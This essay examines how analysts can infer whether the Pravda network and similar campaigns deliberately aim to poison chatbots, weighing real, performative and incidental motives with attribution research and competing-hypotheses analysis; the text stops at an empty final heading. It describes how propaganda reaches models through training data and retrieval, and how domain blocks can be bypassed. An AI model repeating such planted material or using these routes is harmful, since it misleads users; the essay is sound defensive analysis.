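# Inferring intent behind suspected influence operations aimed at AI systems

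## What it means for a campaign to be aimed at AI systems

The Pravda network is a group of automated websites that republish pro-Russian news and commentary in dozens of languages. It had published 15,046,455 articles on 88 sites by 28 October 2026, according to the latest count by CheckFirst, a Finnish company that archives the sites (*Introducing our new Pravda network dataset*, 2026). Few people visit the sites. The United States edition had 955 visits in December 2024, according to the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). The following month, it published 3,474 articles in two days.

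One explanation, widespread since early 2025, is that the operators publish so that chatbots such as ChatGPT will repeat the material. This would make the campaign an AI-targeted influence operation, which is a covert or deceptive campaign meant to change what AI systems say and, through them, what people believe. Intent is the hard part of this definition to establish. Propaganda can turn up in a chatbot's answer because someone planned it, or simply because chatbots draw on the web, which is full of propaganda. A contractor can also make a show of planning it without much caring whether it works.

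### The network and its history

VIGINUM, the French government service that investigates foreign digital interference, exposed the network on 12 February 2024. Its report *Portal Kombat* (2024) covers at least 193 sites with no original content. They copied from Russian and pro-Russian social media accounts (mostly on Telegram), Russian news agencies, and the websites of local institutions. VIGINUM called the whole system "Portal Kombat". "Pravda" strictly means the newer part that addresses foreign audiences, though many writers now use the two names interchangeably.

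The foreign part began in 2023 with five sites, for readers of French, German, Polish, Spanish and English. They published 152,464 articles in under three months, with little care. One machine translation rendered the name of the French foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, as "The Column". The five sites averaged about 31,000 visits each in November 2023.

The rest is much older. In the second part of its report, VIGINUM traced the sites to TigerWeb, a web development company in Simferopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea. Its founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko, had run local news sites since at least 2013. DFRLab's *Russia's so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab with CheckFirst, goes back further, to a Crimean news aggregator that Shevchenko helped create in 2011. Much of the older sites' content is about sport,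 festivals and town business. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, TigerWeb added sites for Ukrainian towns, many of them occupied or near the front, and then the foreign editions.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so Shevchenko cannot have designed the 2013 aggregators with chatbots in mind, though whoever ordered the 2023 foreign editions could have been thinking of them.

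Exposure did not slow the operators down. Within weeks of VIGINUM's report, as EDMO's *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* (2024) records, they had expanded across the European Union. By early 2025 DFRLab was counting 140 subdomains for more than 83 countries and regions, with editions in Welsh, Basque and Galician. The EU sanctioned TigerWeb and Shevchenko in July 2025. CheckFirst counts 6.8 million articles for 2025 and another 5.2 million for 2026 up to late October, which works out at slightly fewer a day than the year before. (Older totals, such as the 7 million that CheckFirst itself used to give, are undercounts. The company has since rebuilt its archive and recovered articles it had missed.)

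The claim that the sites lack readers also needs qualifying, because few people visit them but more see the content elsewhere. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London think tank, found 919 outside websites that had linked to Pravda articles in one year. ISD's *Link by link* (2025) reviews 303 of them, all in English, and about four in five treated the article as a credible source. The Atlantic and Politico were among them. CheckFirst also found more than 1,900 links to the network in 44 language versions of Wikipedia.

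### Two routes into a chatbot's answer

Text from the web can reach a chatbot's answer by training or by retrieval.

Training comes first, months before the public sees a model. The developer collects a very large body of text, much of it from the web and often through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It then filters the text, removes duplicates, and adjusts the model's parameters (also called weights) until the model predicts the text well. The model does not store the pages themselves, and what each page contributed is spread across billions of parameters. A Pravda article can influence the model at this stage only if it was published before the training data's cut-off date, a crawler fetched it, and the developer's filters let it through. It usually also has to be repeated enough to change what the model produces. When DFRLab tested a large Meta model whose training data ended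 in December 2023, it could not properly assess the effect of Pravda content, because the operators had published most of it later.

In retrieval, the chatbot's software responds to a user's question by sending a query to a search engine, fetching some pages and passing their text to the model, which composes an answer from them. An article can therefore appear in an answer within hours of publication. Users often don't know which route produced an answer. All the chatbots that Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) audited for *LLMs grooming or data voids?* had built-in web search, and the researchers left it to each system whether to search for a given question.

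The remedies for retrieval and training data differ sharply. A developer who learns that a site is a propaganda outlet can stop retrieval from it by blocking its domain. For training data, DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026) says the only fix is to retrain the whole model at great expense. That is slightly overstated, since a developer can train a finished model further to reject a particular falsehood once someone has noticed it. Blocking is also incomplete, because it doesn't stop retrieval from a Wikipedia page or news site that has adopted a claim from the Pravda domain.

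### Data voids and LLM grooming

"Data void" is one of two terms that dominate the argument about what the Pravda network is for. It means a topic on which reliable sources are scarce, so poor ones dominate search results. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term in May 2018 in the context of search engines. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) describes how people with ideological, economic or political agendas exploit these gaps. The Pravda sites were benefiting from data voids before anyone connected the network with chatbots. VIGINUM found that pravda-fr.com did not appear among the first Google results for a broad query such as "France Ukraine", but was the top result for the unusual query "leader palestine syndicate" in October 2023.

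The American Sunlight Project introduced the term "LLM grooming" in February 2025 for flooding the web with content so that large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) absorb or retrieve it. The group distinguishes it from ordinary efforts to make a page more visible by its "malign intent". EUvsDisinfo, the EU's project against pro-Kremlin disinformation, also calls it "a deliberate manipulation of large language models". Investigators usually have a large amount of text, some of it in web archives or chatbot answers, and if they call a case LLM grooming, they assume the intent that they were supposed to prove from that text.

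Data voids and manipulation can both be involved, although Alyukov and colleagues' subtitle attributes chatbots' references to Kremlin disinformation to "information gaps, not manipulation". A data void explains why a chatbot that searched for something obscure found a Pravda page, but not why the page was there. Somebody may have put it there to fill the gap. Maristany de las Casas (2025) makes this connection in *Talking points*, writing that hostile states "may be attempting" to influence chatbots by targeting data voids.

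### Real, performative and incidental

If a campaign is really aimed at AI systems, its operator intends to change their outputs. The operator could do this through training or retrieval, and each would call for different conduct. An operator targeting training data wants pages in the crawl archives and can wait a year or two. For retrieval, the operator wants pages to rank high this week for a question people are about to ask.

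Under the performative explanation, the operator mainly wants to be seen trying to influence AI systems. The intended audience may be whoever pays for the campaign. The Social Design Agency, a Moscow contractor under Western sanctions, runs influence campaigns for the Russian presidential administration, and its leaked papers include project proposals with stated aims for chatbots, according to InternetUA's June 2026 summary of a Bloomberg investigation. Such proposals can be plans, sales pitches or both. The audience may also be a foreign public. If people in Germany come to believe that Moscow has corrupted their chatbots, they may trust chatbots less and credit Russia with more power, even if the campaign never changed a chatbot's answers.

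The incidental explanation is that any effect on AI is a by-product of another aim. Several such aims fit at least part of what the Pravda operators do.

- Search-engine optimisation, the craft of getting pages to rank high in search results. It is one of TigerWeb's main services, and the company advertises its skill at "elevating sites to the top of Google or Yandex".
- Saturation aimed at people. The American Sunlight Project lists this itself, as an alternative motive. People tend to believe a claim more once they have met it several times, preferably from several sources, and the links that ISD counted are one way they might.
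- Evasion of sanctions. The EU has banned RT, Sputnik and other Russian state outlets. As of March 2026 the network's five largest sources were TASS, RIA Novosti, Lenta, Komsomolskaya Pravda and RT, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026), which treats the sites mainly as a way round the bans.
- Cheap automation. In November 2018 TigerWeb registered 30 sites within minutes. When one more language costs next to nothing, a Basque edition that carries no Basque news needs no strategy behind it. Money may have played some part as well: DFRLab found that TigerWeb's own website shared a Google advertising code with a set of the early news sites.

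Optimisation is getting harder to distinguish from a deliberate attempt to influence AI systems. Marketing firms now sell "generative engine optimisation", which applies the methods of search optimisation to chatbot answers, and researchers quoted in Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) worry that foreign operators could adopt it in a regulatory grey zone. Chatbots retrieve sources through search, so a site that ranks well for people is also more likely to be retrieved by chatbots, whether or not its owner had them in mind.

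More than one of these explanations can be true. The American Sunlight Project says this about the motives it considers, and it is more plausible still if several parties are involved, each with its own motives. VIGINUM raised the hypothesis that TigerWeb works for an operator VIGINUM could not identify. If so, TigerWeb may want its fee, the customer may want large article counts to show to a superior, and the Russian state may want people in Paris to be able to read its news agencies. Chatbots could pick up the material even if none of them cared about chatbots. Any of them could also have started to care later, for instance after the Western press reported in 2025 that the method worked. A claim about intent should therefore specify whose intent it concerns and at what date.

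### Who, why, whether it could work and whether it did

People often conflate four questions about AI-targeted operations: who is responsible (attribution), what they wanted (intent), whether their methods could have achieved it (capability), and whether anything changed (effect).

The Pravda network is firmly attributed to TigerWeb, but attribution beyond TigerWeb is uncertain. Its capability to influence models depends on practical matters such as whether crawlers can read its pages and whether developers' filters would keep them. Audits of chatbots disagree about its effect. Some writers are very sure of its intent, including DFRLab, which holds that the network is "almost certainly intended" to shape the responses of certain models. Andreyeva, in *Taming the Machines*, concludes from the near-absence of visitors and followers that the network's primary purpose is to taint training data.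 That inference does not account for other reasons to run a site with few visitors, or for the people who come across its articles through links.

An operation's effect on a model is also poor evidence of intent. DFRLab gave Meta's model the opening of a January 2023 article by RT, and the model completed the rest almost word for word. RT is a broadcaster with a human audience, so the result can be explained without a plan to target AI. A lack of effect doesn't rule out intent either, because an operator can try to influence a model and fail. DFRLab concludes that the success of such efforts varies greatly and "often by chance".

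### Which decisions depend on the answer

Sanctions require a finding about purpose, but that purpose need not concern AI. The Council of the European Union listed TigerWeb and Shevchenko on 15 July 2025, according to *Russian hybrid threats*, an announcement by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). In its *Council Implementing Regulation implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2642* (2025), the Council gave as its grounds that they spread pro-Russian content aimed at Western countries through "so-called 'informational portals'" and so took part in coordinated information manipulation. It did not mention chatbots. A government that wanted to punish an attempt to influence AI systems specifically would have to show that someone made such an attempt.

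Some public accusations state openly that a campaign is aimed at AI systems. In October 2026, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces warned that Russia floods chatbots with millions of fake articles so that they repeat Kremlin narratives as fact (Mukhina, 2026, *How one invented claim becomes a chatbot’s confident answer in cognitive warfare*). This warning attributes a purpose to Russia, and a large number of articles alone cannot establish that purpose.

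Intent also matters for warnings because an alarmed official warning gives the operator the attention it wants if the campaign is staged for a foreign public. An EU official has urged AI companies to cooperate in detecting LLM grooming (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Cooperate to detect 'LLM grooming,' EU official tells AI companies*). Companies can detect copied text and linked domains, but they cannot determine the operator's motive from a crawl log.

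A developer can drop an unreliable site from search results and training data without knowing its owner's intent. For example, a site that machine-translates state media and gets a minister's name wrong is a bad source whatever its owner wants. Publishing reliable material where a data void exists doesn't require knowing the intent either. Intent matters again only when the developer estimates how long the filter will work, because an operator who is targeting chatbots will notice the block and look for a way around it.

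## How attribution research separates who did it from why

Most methods for attributing online operations come from cybersecurity, where investigators first want to know who broke into a network. Researchers later adapted these methods to propaganda. They work well for connecting a website to a company, and sometimes a company to a government, but they reveal much less about what the company or government wanted. Research in international relations is more useful for inferring motive, because states have always had to guess at each other's intentions.

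### From the break-in to the motive

In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) divide the investigation of a hack into three levels. At the tactical level, investigators establish how the intruders got in. At the operational level, they work out what the attack consisted of and what kind of attacker was behind it. The strategic level covers who is responsible and why they did it.

Although "who" and "why" share a level here, evidence for one may not help with the other. In 2014 a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike traced the handle "cpyy", used in a series of breaches, to a person called Chen Ping. Photographs in Chen's online album then led the researcher to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese military unit. Rid and Buchanan find this convincing as attribution, but the photographs can't show what the people in that building wanted from a particular victim.

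Rid and Buchanan expect uncertainty to grow as questions move from the technical to the political. Forensic traces can show how an intruder got in, but investigators have to form and test hypotheses about the motive. "Exploit code rarely reveals motivation," they write, and more technical detail doesn't necessarily make the strategic answers more certain. Similarly, CheckFirst's archive of 15 million articles from the Pravda network makes it fairly clear how the sites work, but another million articles would hardly help determine their purpose.

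There are exceptions. Rid and Buchanan think a financial motive is easier to identify than a political one, and code occasionally reveals what its authors were interested in. The malware used in the Ouroboros espionage operation contained the search terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue". The equivalent in a website network would be a feature that makes sense only if the intended readers are machines. Wasted effort is harder to interpret. Intruders who attack the same target again after succeeding may belong to a large organisation that gives confused orders, so repetition on the Pravda sites could come from bad management as easily as from a plan to flood training data.

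A wider range of sources helps most with motive. In 1998, intrusions known as Moonlight Maze were discovered at the Pentagon, NASA and several universities. American investigators combined digital traces with intercepted communications, human sources and overhead images of suspect buildings, and attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Outside researchers rarely have comparable evidence unless someone leaks it.

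Even agencies with such access can be less sure of purpose than of responsibility. In January 2017 the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) published a joint assessment of Russian interference in the previous year's US election. All three had high confidence that Vladimir Putin had ordered an influence campaign, and they had high confidence about some of its goals. The CIA and FBI also had high confidence that Moscow had aspired to help Donald Trump's chances, but the NSA had only moderate confidence in that judgment.

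### Technical, behavioural and contextual evidence

Propaganda is harder to attribute than hacking, because it mixes with what real people say and is often legal. *Attributing Information Influence Operations* (Pamment and Smith, 2022) therefore adapts the methods used to attribute hacking. It distinguishes technical evidence (such as domain ownership and IP addresses), behavioural evidence (how accounts and sites post, copy and amplify) and contextual evidence (the content, its political setting and the adversary's motivations). Investigators may find each kind in open sources, in platforms' private data or in classified intelligence. They must also assess, legally and ethically, whether to blame anyone publicly.

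Motive falls under contextual evidence, which Pamment and Smith consider the most difficult to study. Two analysts can read the same text differently, depending on culture and period. Analysts often ask who benefits, but an operator can make a campaign look like someone else's, and some have planted clues to do this. Published research still relies heavily on context. Of 59 reports that Pamment and Smith reviewed, 83% analysed the geopolitical background, while only 15% looked up who owned a web domain.

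On the Pravda network, technical evidence leads to TigerWeb, behavioural evidence shows automated copying, and contextual evidence shows that the articles favour Russia. All of this is compatible with a campaign aimed at chatbots and with one aimed at people. An article accusing Ukrainian officials of corruption can have the same wording whether it was written for a voter in Lyon or for a web crawler, and the Russian state benefits either way. Asking who benefits helps narrow down sponsors, and Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2024), an adaptation of the framework, uses the question for that purpose. The question is close to useless for separating a real attempt to influence AI systems from an incidental effect on them.

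Smith, Pamment and colleagues tested the framework on Russian cases in *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (2026). They described technical evidence as often more definitive and contextual evidence as more interpretive. They rated how much responsibility a state bears on a scale borrowed from Jason Healey, a cyber policy scholar. The scale runs from states that prohibit an operation, through those that ignore, encourage, shape or coordinate it, to those that conduct it with their own staff. In their most detailed case, they concluded with high confidence that the Russian state had shaped or coordinated a campaign built on corruption stories.

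Healey's scale measures how close an operator is to a government, using signs such as shared narratives, payments and direct command. A government could order a contractor to set up a network of websites, which would put the contractor near the top of the scale, but let the contractor decide whether to target chatbots.

### How the EU links channels to states

The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) has its own scheme for ranking channels by their closeness to a state, the FIMI (foreign information manipulation and interference) Exposure Matrix. EEAS (2025), the service's third threat report, introduced the scheme, and EEAS (2026) applied it to about 3,000 of the channels that recurred most often in the previous year's incidents. Of these, 2.5% were official state channels, 7% were state-controlled outlets and 4.5% were state-linked channels, whose connection is covert. The remaining 86% were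 "state-aligned", meaning the EEAS had not attributed them to any state. The text accompanying the report's network graph gives 91% for that last group, and the EEAS doesn't explain the discrepancy.

In the graph, a line connects two channels if they took part in the same incident. This is weak evidence of common control and weaker evidence of common purpose. In one case from the report, a network of fake accounts on X boosted both Operation Overload, which is aligned with Russia, and Spamouflage, which is aligned with China. The EEAS infers that different customers can hire the same amplifiers.

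The EEAS also groups persistent activity into "information manipulation sets" and presumes that each set comes from one actor, even if that actor is unknown. It treats the Pravda network as a Russia-aligned set, so it can track the network without establishing who is ultimately behind it.

The EEAS scheme does include intent, because it defines an incident as an action carried out "with the intent to deceive". But intending to deceive readers is different from intending to change a model. A site that poses as a local news service and hides its operators could meet the definition even if its owner had never thought about AI models.

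The EEAS writes only that the network is "suspected" of LLM grooming. Elsewhere in the report, it describes the newer editions, such as the Basque one, as targeting regional communities with stories about autonomy and identity, though it doubts that they reach those communities. The report therefore gives the same network two intended audiences, human readers and language models, without weighing them against each other.

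### Signals, indices and costs

Robert Jervis, a political scientist, asked in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) why one state should believe anything another state says or does. He distinguished signals from indices. A signal, such as a diplomatic promise, gets its meaning from a shared understanding, and a dishonest government can send it as easily as an honest one. An index carries some evidence of its own, because observers believe it is tied to the actor's real capabilities or intentions. A private conversation is an index if the speakers don't know anyone is listening.

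A contractor's proposal to reshape what chatbots say is a signal, because it is easy to write and a contractor who didn't mean it would write much the same thing. Internal records would be an index if they showed staff asking chatbots questions, finding that the answers ignored their pages, and rewriting those pages, provided the staff didn't expect outsiders or the customer to read the records. Article counts are more like signals, since both customers and journalists can see them.

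Jervis noted that observers only *believe* that indices are hard to fake. An actor who learns which ones they trust can manipulate them. If researchers publish a list of design features that reveal an interest in AI, a contractor that wants to look dangerous can add those features to its sites.

Later scholars worked out when a signal deserves belief even though its sender has reasons to lie. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that sending such a signal must leave a pretender worse off. In 1997 James Fearon distinguished two ways for a government to send one. It can sink costs, for instance by mobilising troops, or tie its hands by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break.

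The size of the Pravda network is weak evidence of intent to influence chatbots, because automation keeps the expense low and a contractor can pass it on to the customer. A bigger project may even bring the contractor more income. James Pamment and Darejan Tsurtsumia's study of the Social Design Agency describes how that contractor presented its exposure in the West as success. A contract that paid only for measured changes in chatbot answers would be better evidence, because it would show that the customer cared about the result and that the contractor had staked its fee on it.

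### Leaders and analysts notice different things

Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) examines which indicators Britain used to assess Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and which the Carter and Reagan administrations used to assess the Soviet Union. Leaders relied on their existing beliefs and on vivid impressions, especially from personal meetings with the other side. Intelligence agencies concentrated on military capabilities, which they had the staff and expertise to track. Neither group consistently gave costly signals the weight they deserve in theory.

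Something similar could easily happen with chatbots. A minister may give more weight to one screenshot of a chatbot repeating a false story about their country than to a long report. A company that archives websites will measure volume, and a firm that audits chatbots will measure how often they repeat false claims. None of these observers is looking directly at the operator's purpose.

In the 2026 EEAS report, the analysts write "suspected", but the foreword by Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, states without qualification that operators are flooding the internet "in an effort to manipulate results". This could just be a matter of drafting, since forewords are short and political, but someone who reads only the first page will come away with a firmer accusation than the analysts made.

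### One network, several uses

Investigators can see everything an operator does and still not know why. Ben Buchanan shows this for hacking in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017). A state may break into a rival's network to prepare an attack or to learn about attacks the rival is preparing, and the break-in looks much the same in both cases. A foothold gained for defence can also be used for attack later. The state that discovers the intruder can't rule out a planned attack and may respond in kind, which makes both sides less secure. This is a version of the security dilemma, an older idea in international relations that one state's defences can frighten another.

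A network of translated news sites is ambiguous in the same way, since the same pages can serve human readers and chatbots. But the analogy is limited, because in Buchanan's cases the alternative to an attack may be honest self-defence, and a state that mistakes it for an attack may provoke a conflict nobody wanted. In the Pravda case, the main alternatives to AI targeting include covert propaganda for human readers and sanctions evasion. An analyst who wrongly accuses the operators of targeting chatbots is wrong about their method, but the operators may well be hostile anyway.

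### Whether anyone can know intentions

Some scholars think inferring intent is hopeless, or nearly so. John Mearsheimer argues in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that states can never be certain of each other's intentions. Sebastian Rosato makes the case at length in "The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers" (2014). He argues that intentions are in the minds of a few people who have reasons to hide or misrepresent them, and that they can change. He reviews the evidence other scholars rely on, including declarations, arms policies and a state's form of government, and finds all of it compatible with both good and bad intentions.

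Rosato asks whether great powers can be confident that others are benign, now and in the future. The intent behind a contractor's past project is easier to infer in one respect, because companies write proposals and invoices, but the contractor, the customer and the state may each have wanted something different, which complicates the inference.

The usual reply is that decisions rarely require certainty. Charles Glaser, for example, argued in an exchange with Rosato that states can learn enough about each other to change what they should do, even if doubt remains. Jeffrey Friedman's *War and Chance* (2019) defends using explicit probabilities in foreign policy, even where evidence is thin, because officials who refuse to estimate a probability still have to act as if they had one.

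Suppose a precaution costs *C* and prevents a loss *L*, but only if the operator really is targeting AI systems. The precaution is worth taking when the probability of a real attempt is greater than *C/L*. If watching for the operator's new domains costs a tenth of the damage it would prevent, a developer should do it at any probability above 10%, whether the true figure is 30% or 70%. The threshold is higher for a public accusation because a mistaken one does more harm. Rosato's argument is strongest against claims of near-certainty.

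### Stating probability and confidence

Intelligence agencies try to distinguish how likely a claim is to be true from their confidence in that judgement, which depends on how good its basis is, including the quality of the sources and how much rests on assumption. Two analysts may both put the chance that an operator is targeting chatbots at 60%, but if one has only article counts and the other has the operator's internal emails, they should report different levels of confidence.

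In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2015, sets the terms for probability. British analysts use a "probability yardstick".

| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
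| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The British probability scale leaves gaps between its bands so that analysts don't spend time on differences of a percentage point. Britain and the United States both grade confidence separately from probability, as low, moderate or high, and the American directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence.

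Research on influence operations is less strict about separating likelihood from confidence. Smith and colleagues print a table that aligns several scales, matching "even chance" with moderate confidence and "almost certainly not true" with very low confidence. This confuses the two, because someone who judges a claim almost certainly false may have excellent evidence and therefore high confidence in that judgment. Their advice to define every grade explicitly, and to report a range where confidence varies within a network, is sound.

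In the Pravda case, DFRLab used the phrase "almost certainly intended". DFRLab isn't bound by either government's scale, but an official who uses one would take the phrase to mean a probability of at least 95%. The EEAS prefers the word "suspected", which isn't on either scale, and readers could take it to mean almost anything from 20% to 80%.

Confidence also affects whether it is worth waiting for more evidence. Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser argued in a 2018 article that analysts should say how much their estimate might move if new information arrived. An official who hears "60%, and a leaked contract could change that completely" has a reason to look for the contract before accusing anyone. If the analysts expect nothing new to turn up, the official has little reason to wait.

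## Testing rival explanations, and whether the technique helps analysts

Before estimating a 60% chance that an operator is targeting chatbots, an analyst should compare that explanation with the others. Intelligence agencies teach a procedure for this called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer of the CIA developed in the 1970s. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (1999) describes how analysts usually pick the explanation that seems most likely, look for evidence that fits it, find plenty, and stop. Heuer objects that most of this evidence would fit the other explanations too.

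### The eight steps

1. List the possible explanations, preferably in a group whose members have different backgrounds. Heuer tells analysts to keep any explanation that is merely unproven and to drop only those with evidence against them. He gives deception as an example, since a competent deceiver leaves few traces. The performative explanation needs the same protection, because a contractor who is only pretending to influence chatbots will hardly put that in writing.
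2. List the evidence and arguments, including one's own assumptions. For each explanation, ask what should be visible if it were true, and note what is missing. An operator who really wants to change chatbots' answers would presumably check those answers from time to time.
3. Draw a matrix with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item at a time and decide whether it is consistent with each explanation.
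4. Refine the matrix. Reword unclear explanations, consider merging any that the evidence can't distinguish, and delete items that fit every explanation equally well (but keep a record of them).
5. Work down the columns and try to disprove each explanation. The one with the least evidence against it is provisionally the most likely.
6. Find the few items that decide the result, and consider what would follow if they were wrong, misleading or open to another reading.
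7. Report how likely all the explanations are, not just the favourite.
8. Name the future observations that would be a reason to change the judgement.

The following matrix is for an invented contractor that runs a network of news sites. C means consistent, I inconsistent, and II strongly inconsistent.

| Evidence | Real | Performative | Incidental |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sites publish thousands of copied articles a day | C | C | C |
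| Few people visit the sites | C | C | C |
| An internal plan sets a target for AI platforms | C | C | II |
| Leaked files contain no checks of what chatbots answer | I | C | C |
| The contractor sends its customer press reports about its influence on chatbots | C | C | I |

The top two rows don't help an investigator choose between the explanations, and more evidence of the same kind wouldn't either. Heuer compares such evidence to a fever, which is a good sign that a patient is ill but a poor guide to which illness. He calls evidence "diagnostic" if it changes the relative likelihood of the explanations. Evidence consistent with a real attempt to influence AI is therefore useful only if it fits at least one of the other explanations less well. Accounts of the Pravda network often lead with its millions of articles and its lack of visitors, but an analyst would drop both from this matrix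 at step 4.

If an I counts as one point against an explanation and an II as two, the incidental explanation has three points against it, the real explanation has one, and the performative explanation has none. The performative explanation is ahead of the real one only because the leaked files contain no checks of chatbots. If the contractor kept records of such checks on a computer the leak didn't cover, the two explanations are tied. An analyst should notice this at step 6, and could then list the missing records at step 8 as evidence to look for.

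### From symbols to probabilities

Heuer meant the count as a rough guide and wanted the analyst to make the final decision. Later versions of ACH depend more on the score. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) describes a common scale from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), on which only the negative ratings count towards the result. If explanation A has four ratings of 2 and one of −2, and explanation B has three zeros, a 1 and a −1, ACH ranks B as more likely, although almost nothing supports it.

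This rule seems to come from Karl Popper's argument that evidence can refute a scientific theory but never prove it. Mandel and colleagues point out that Popper was writing about universal claims, such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes. A claim about what one contractor wanted in a particular year is rarely so easy to refute.

Heuer also mentioned a more exact option, which is to write a probability in each cell instead of a symbol. The analyst asks how likely the evidence would be if the explanation were true. Bayes' rule then gives the effect of the evidence on any two explanations, A and B:

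posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

*P*(A | E) / *P*(B | E) = [*P*(A) / *P*(B)] × [*P*(E | A) / *P*(E | B)]

The prior odds are how likely A is compared with B before the analyst considers the evidence E, and the posterior odds are the same comparison afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of E under A divided by its probability under B. If E is 90% likely under both, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, which is Heuer's point about fevers in mathematical form.

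The next table works through an example with two items of evidence. All the numbers in it are invented.

| | Real | Performative | Incidental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Likelihood of "few human readers" | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Probability after this item | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Likelihood of "an internal plan sets a target for AI platforms" | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
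| Probability after both items | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

The third row comes from multiplying each prior by its likelihood, which gives 0.32, 0.14 and 0.24, and dividing each product by their total, 0.70. The same procedure with the second item gives the last row, which doesn't quite add up to 1 because of rounding.

The lack of readers barely changes the probabilities. The plan nearly eliminates the incidental explanation, because an operator with no interest in AI would be very unlikely to write one. But it does little to distinguish a real attempt from a performative one, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.25. The real explanation ends up almost three times as likely as the performative one mainly because it started out twice as likely. If the priors for real and performative are swapped, the same evidence makes the performative explanation most likely at 0.57, with the real one at 0.41.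 The incidental explanation stays at 0.02 either way.

An analyst who used this method on a real case would have to defend the priors. ACH doesn't include them, and nobody has a list of past influence campaigns sorted by true motive from which to calculate them. Trying several sets, as above, at least shows which conclusions depend on them. More diagnostic evidence would also make the priors matter less. If investigators found a log of staff privately checking chatbots' answers, and such a log was ten times as likely under a real attempt as under a performative one, the odds of a real attempt would rise from about 3 to 1 to about 29 to 1.

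Analysts often confuse the probability of the evidence given an explanation with the probability of the explanation given the evidence. Pope, Jøsang and McAnally (2006), in *Formal Methods of Countering Deception and Misperception in Intelligence Analysis*, repeat an example about krypton gas. An analyst who detects the gas in a Middle Eastern country may conclude that the country is probably enriching uranium. But oil companies also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks, so it is fairly likely to be present even without a nuclear programme. Concluding from the Pravda network's few visitors that there is a plan to taint training data has the same weakness.

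How the analyst combines the numbers also matters. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes a British defence manual that correctly has analysts judge likelihoods, but then tells them to convert their judgements to scores and add them up. Bayes' rule requires multiplication. Adding the likelihoods in the invented example gives 1.30 for real, 1.10 for performative and 0.62 for incidental. The incidental explanation would still have about half the score of the leading one, when it should be almost ruled out.

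### Explanations that overlap

The calculation above assumes that exactly one of the three explanations is true. Pope and colleagues require the same of any set of hypotheses in their version of ACH. This assumption fits influence operations poorly, because a contractor can want both to change chatbots' answers and to have the customer see the effort.

One remedy is to define each explanation by the operator's main aim. This keeps the columns formally separate, but analysts may end up arguing about what "main" means. Another is to ask separately whether the operator meant to change AI outputs and whether it wanted an audience for the attempt. The yes-or-no answers give four possible combinations, and a sincere effort with a good sales pitch is a "yes" to both. The analyst may also need separate matrices for the contractor, the customer and the state.

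Sometimes it is better to merge columns, which Heuer recommends considering when little evidence distinguishes them. Given the plan in the invented example, the probability that somebody either tried to influence AI or made a show of trying is about 0.98, but the plan doesn't support a confident choice between the two. Pope and colleagues' method lets analysts state a belief about such a combination of explanations, which is more honest than forcing a choice.

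### Evidence that shares a source

Multiplying likelihoods item by item also assumes that the items are independent given the explanation. If two newspapers reported the same leaked plan in the invented example and the analyst counted each report separately, the probability of the incidental explanation would fall from about 2% to about 0.1%, although the analyst would have learned nothing new. For instance, InternetUA's summary of a Bloomberg investigation into the Social Design Agency should not count as a second source.

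Items of evidence can be dependent in less obvious ways. Copied articles, bad machine translation and huge output could all result from one decision to automate a site cheaply. Their three rows in the matrix would then contain little more information than one.

ACH includes no guidance on handling correlated evidence, and it may make the problem worse. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, describe an earlier experiment they ran with a colleague, in which people using ACH rated two perfectly correlated items as if they were independent. When the researchers made the overlap more obvious, the mistake became more common.

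The simplest safeguard is to trace each item of evidence to its origin and put everything from the same origin in one row. A Bayesian belief network, a diagram of how explanations and evidence depend on each other, can handle more complicated cases if the analyst has some basis for the probabilities.

A key assumptions check helps to find rows of a matrix that depend on the same assumption. Analysts write down everything that must be true for their judgement to hold, then ask why they believe each assumption and when it might fail. For a leak, the list would include that the documents are genuine, reasonably complete, and written by someone with some influence over what the company did. The US government's 2009 *Tradecraft Primer* lists the check as a separate technique, while Heuer includes a similar one in step 6. He admits that it is hard to know which assumptions to question, but thinks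 the matrix helps by showing which ones affect the result.

### Evidence that someone planted

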